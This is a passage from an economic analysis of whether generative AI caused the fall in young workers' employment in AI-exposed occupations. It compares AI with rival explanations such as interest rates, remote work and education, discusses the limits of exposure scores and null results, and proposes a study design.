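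Young workers can lose ground in AI-exposed industries for reasons other than AI, as they did around past recessions. Meng and Chen used Census Bureau data to measure how employment of people aged 22 to 24 changed in these industries, relative to other industries and to workers aged 35 to 44. It fell by about 16 percent in the recent period, compared with 15 percent around the 2001 recession and 18 percent around the 2008–09 recession, when there was no generative AI. The recent pattern isn't identical, because employment of older workers in exposed industries has held up, whereas it fell in those recessions.

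### Interest rates and the months before ChatGPT

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the rate rises explain the fall in hiring better than AI does. Job adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. Almost half the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers came by June 2023, but the business version of ChatGPT came out only that August. Google sells AI and has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates are easy to check.

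They also point out that a hiring freeze always looks worst for the youngest workers. If an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65 and nobody joins or leaves for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody new joins at 22. The group aged 26 to 30 still has 500, because the people who turn 26 replace those who turn 31.

Workers ageing out of the youngest group can explain why that group shrinks most, but this also happens in occupations that AI hardly affects, so something else must have reduced hiring more in exposed jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet think it was interest rates. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs, and these industries employ 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

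In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply, the ADP researchers used earlier estimates of how employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. Construction jobs react strongly, and occupations more exposed to AI react less on average. Adjusting for this sensitivity only changed the gap in their latest payroll data from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The test is weak, though, because the estimates come from before 2020, mostly reflect industries that make or build things, and don't separate young workers from old ones.

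The timing after 2022 is better evidence that interest rates are not the whole explanation, because the gap for young workers kept widening as rates levelled off and then fell. But the ADP researchers acknowledge that once they allow for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. Other causes therefore probably account for at least part of the earlier fall.

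Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the months before ChatGPT in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each occupation group were to be claiming benefits. Workers in AI-exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim than other workers. That gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025.

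They then let the difference between exposed and other occupations vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Exposure to AI seems to have had a large effect after ChatGPT's release when the rate is left out, but the effect is no longer significant once the rate is included. However, interest rates and AI use both rose in 2022 and 2023, so their effects may be hard to separate statistically.

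Unemployment claims miss young people who never got an AI-exposed job, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022 entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the drop began before ChatGPT's release. The profiles record jobs only through 2024, so they don't cover 2026, when the CPS decline is largest. Higher interest rates may have started the hiring slump, and AI may have prolonged it.

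The best available estimate of the interest-rate effect comes from a Census Bureau study by Tucker. According to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the fall in young workers' employment in exposed industries to monetary policy.

### The slump in technology jobs

Technology firms expanded quickly during the pandemic and began to contract in late 2022. A change in American tax law that year stopped firms from immediately deducting software development costs. If either the contraction or the tax change were the main cause, the gap should shrink when researchers leave technology out.

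Leaving out technology jobs hardly changes the results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got almost the same result when they excluded computer occupations, and a slightly smaller gap when they excluded technology firms. In the Current Population Survey, the decline among workers under 30 is 8.1 percent without computer and mathematical occupations and 7.9 percent with them.

### Remote work

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation because it spread through many of the same occupations as AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, ranked occupations by exposure to each and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. New recruits are harder to train over video calls than in person, so firms with remote teams may prefer people who already know the job.

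Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested remote work and AI separately, each seemed to reduce the share of new hires going to junior workers. A large difference in exposure to either one (two standard deviations) was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply, often until they couldn't distinguish it from zero.

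Lambert and Schindler also found that firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors from 2023 to 2025. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of exposure scores because it uses what employers actually offered. But it measures the junior share of hiring, which can fall because firms hire more senior people. They also say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI.

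Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais reached a similar conclusion for graduates in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026). Unemployment among American graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25. The increase was concentrated in jobs that people can do from home, and the economists estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise up to 2024. Records from one large company support their explanation. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and resumed hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams spread across several places.

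To separate the effects of AI and remote work, researchers need occupations where the two don't coincide. Bank tellers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while therapists and lawyers are less exposed and often can. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers did worse in exposed occupations, whether or not the jobs could be done remotely. Adjusting for remote work reduced their gap only from 17.9 points to between 15 and 17. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job adverts and classify people by the seniority of the role, while they use ADP payroll records and classify people by age.

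The CPS results fall in between. Adjusting for the *change* in remote work since 2023 leaves the decline among workers under 30 at 7.3 percent. Adjusting for the *level* of remote work as well, or for the share of hours people work remotely, reduces it to between 4 and 5 percent, with a much wider margin of error.

These adjustments assume that remote work and AI act separately, but the two may interact. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine digital tasks that machines could then take over. Suppose a junior analyst used to pick up work by sitting in on meetings. When the firm went remote, her manager started sending her written requests with the files attached, and two years later the manager sends the same requests to an AI agent. Because remote work made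 this change possible, a study that holds remote work constant would also remove part of AI's effect.

### What remained after the tests

The table compares the main tests. The ADP column shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth. The CPS column shows the fall in the number of workers under 30 for each 12 points of extra exposure.

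| Adjustment | ADP records | CPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra adjustment | 17.9 points | 7.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | Not tested |
| Remote work | 15.2 to 17.3 points | 4.3 to 7.3% |
| Computer occupations left out | Almost unchanged | 8.1% |
| Mix of industries | Not in this test | 6.4% |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 points | Already in every estimate |
| Interest rates, remote work and graduates together | 8.0 points (not significant) | Not tested |

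Education makes the most difference in the ADP records, but how to interpret it is disputed. Graduates who studied through the pandemic may be less well prepared, which would be a cause separate from AI. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so jobs with a high share of graduates may simply be the ones AI can do. The gap due to AI could be about 9 points under the first explanation and about 18 under the second.

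Brookings lists tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers among the other possible causes that differ between occupations, but neither the ADP team nor the CPS team adjusts for them directly.

### New apps and new laws

The most obvious other cause of growth in gig work is the apps themselves, as the pandemic delivery boom showed. A student in a town that has just got its first delivery app may sign up whether or not AI has changed the market for office jobs. Comparing sign-ups in the same city by people from occupations more and less exposed to AI would separate the two causes, since both groups have the same apps.

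Employment law can change how many workers are counted as contractors without changing the work they do. California's contractor law, AB5, took effect in January 2020 and required companies to treat workers as employees unless the working arrangement passed a three-part test. That November, voters approved Proposition 22, which exempted app-based drivers. California's figures for 2020 therefore reflect a new law, an exemption from it and a pandemic. A study of gig work should check whether its results hold without California.

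A similar problem may now arise in Europe. The EU's Platform Work Directive gave member states until December 2, 2026 to create a legal presumption of employment for platform workers whose work the platform controls. Couriers who become employees will no longer be counted as self-employed, even if they do the same work for the same app, and analysts could mistake this for a decline in gig work.

A change in employment law can raise the official rate of multiple jobholding even if nobody takes on more work. A woman who delivers for two apps as a contractor doesn't count as a multiple jobholder in the American statistics, but she would if a new law made her an employee of one of them. Reclassifying 200,000 people like her would add about 0.12 percentage points to the rate.

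### Scores that disagree

All the exposure studies depend on knowing which jobs AI affects. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), some later studies use Eloundou and colleagues' scores without mentioning the limits stated in the original paper.

Newer AI exposure scores can be very similar to older ones overall and still disagree about office work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three AI models rate almost 18,000 tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but only 0.38 to 0.43 among the tasks that weren't ruled out as physical work.

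An invented example with five occupations shows how this can happen.

| Occupation | Score A | Score B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roofer | 5 | 5 |
| Cleaner | 10 | 10 |
| Lawyer | 60 | 80 |
| Accountant | 70 | 70 |
| Editor | 80 | 60 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.92 because both separate desk jobs from manual ones, but they rank the three desk jobs in opposite orders. Studies using either score would probably find that desk jobs had done worse than roofing, but they could disagree about whether editors or lawyers had done worse. Comparing desk jobs with manual jobs also brings back the rival causes, since remote work and the pandemic affected the two groups differently.

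The scores also vary with the AI model that produces them. The three models that Dominski and colleagues used ranked occupations in nearly the same order, but GPT gave the highest average score for the technology before ChatGPT and the lowest for AI agents, while Claude did the reverse. Dominski and colleagues averaged the three and focused on differences between occupations. They also repeated the analysis with two older sets of scores, one from Eloundou and colleagues, and found declines of 9 to 10 percent among workers under 30, so their main result doesn't depend on the choice of score.

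### Capability, use and the firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores measure what AI can do, so Dominski and colleagues compared theirs with a survey that asked workers whether they used generative AI at work. Differences in exposure explained about half of the variation in use between occupations. Web developers were among the ten occupations whose exposure had risen most, and 43 percent of them reported using generative AI. Among dining room attendants and similar food service staff, whose exposure had risen least, 35 percent did. Figures for individual occupations are rough, because some had as few as 20 respondents.

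Scores based on actual use avoid some of this problem, but they aren't always independent evidence. Meng and Chen point out that one such score, based on conversations with Claude, counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had already rated as feasible for AI. The two scores may therefore agree because they share the same mistakes.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead because the two groups differ to begin with. Suppose one insurer is losing customers and buys AI to cut costs, while its growing rival sees no need to. The first insurer lays off clerks and the second hires them. Comparing the two would make AI look responsible for the whole difference, although the first insurer would have cut jobs anyway. The comparison can also understate the jobs lost to AI if growing firms have more money to spend on it, as the Dutch firms that automated did. Company announcements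 don't help much because, as Brookings notes, a chief executive would rather attribute a layoff to AI than admit to having hired too many people.

### What a finding of "no effect" can rule out

Several studies have found no clear fall in total employment in occupations exposed to AI, but this is reassuring only if a real fall would have shown up in their data.

Survey data show that Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, total employment would have fallen by only about 2 percent. In their paper on null results, Meng and Chen tested whether existing studies could have detected such a loss.

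In Meng and Chen's main comparison, each hour of AI use saves about 0.36 hours of work. If people in an occupation spent a tenth of their working time using AI, and employers converted all of the savings into job cuts, employment in that occupation would fall by about 3.6 percent. The table shows that figure next to the largest fall that the CPS data can't rule out. Both comparisons follow earlier studies that found no clear effect, one by the Budget Lab at Yale and one by Bharat Chandar of the ADP team.

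| Comparison | Fall if all saved time became job cuts | Largest fall the data allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Based on the Budget Lab's study | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, after removing a trend from 2015–2019 | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Based on Chandar's study | 3.5% | 4.5% |

In each row the data are consistent with a fall larger than the extreme case, so a finding of "no effect" is as compatible with employers having turned all the saved time into job cuts as with their having cut no jobs. The calculation assumes that employment responds to AI the same way in every occupation and that AI use rises in proportion to the exposure score. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results.

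An effect of AI on second jobs would be even harder to see. If AI displaced 300,000 American workers and a fifth of them took gig work or second jobs, that would be 60,000 people, or about 0.04 percent of US employment. The official multiple-jobholding rate rose from 5.1 to 5.4 percent between late winter and summer 2026, an increase of about 490,000 people, roughly eight times as many.

Sampling error alone could hide the 60,000. Suppose the CPS reaches 50,000 employed people in a month. Each of them then represents about 3,300 workers, and the 60,000 would appear as 18 people. For a rate of 5.4 percent in a simple random sample,

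margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.054 × 0.946 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 0.2 percentage points

The margin of error for a change between two separate samples is about 0.28 percentage points, or 460,000 people. If one in five displaced workers took extra work, AI would have to displace about 2.3 million people before the change clearly exceeded that margin.

Looking only at exposed occupations helps only a little. If all 300,000 came from occupations with 10 million workers, the 60,000 would be 0.6 percent of that group. But the survey would include only about 3,000 people from the group, so a single month's margin of error would be 0.8 percentage points. Combining a year of surveys would narrow the margin, but clerks who had become couriers would still not be counted in the exposed group.

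### A study that could separate the causes

To test each step from AI adoption to insecure income, researchers would have to follow individuals out of jobs exposed to AI and know whether their employers used it. Most of the necessary records exist, but different organisations hold them.

| What researchers need | Closest existing source | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's jobs and pay | Payroll files and employers' reports to the states | Self-employment |
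| Income from apps and freelancing | Tax forms from platforms and clients | Published counts end in 2023 |
| Occupation, or field of study for people no firm has hired | Payroll job titles and college records | A link to later gig income |
| Each employer's use of AI, and when it began | Business spending records and the Danish workplace survey | A link to American workers' incomes |

The study could start with everyone who worked as a claims clerk in 2024 and follow them for five years, whatever they did next. It would compare clerks at insurers that adopted AI early with clerks at insurers that adopted it later, as Bessen and colleagues did for automation in the Netherlands. The early adopters might still be the insurers in financial trouble, so a better comparison would use a reason for adopting AI that had nothing to do with an insurer's finances. For example, if a software supplier added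 AI to its claims system, insurers that had chosen that supplier years before would get it sooner than the rest.

Researchers would check whether more clerks left the insurers that adopted AI early than left other insurers, whether more of them then had income from apps or second jobs, and whether their total income fell or varied more. Comparing clerks in the same city would hold the available apps and the local law constant. If platform income rose equally among clerks at both kinds of insurer, AI would be an unlikely cause. A separate group of recent graduates, sorted by field of study, would cover people who never got a job exposed to AI.

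The closest effort in 2026 is the Canaries Dashboard, which Stanford's Digital Economy Lab built with ADP Research. It publishes monthly figures by occupation, so outsiders can see whether the gap for young workers is still growing. In Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson said of the gap, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

The dashboard leaves out gig work. It also can't yet show what caused the gap, because ADP removes firms' identities from the data, so researchers can't match firms to records of AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rougher comparison between states. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most relative to the workforce. The fall was smallest in the states with the lowest use. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states that use Claude heavily may also have more remote work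 and more technology firms.
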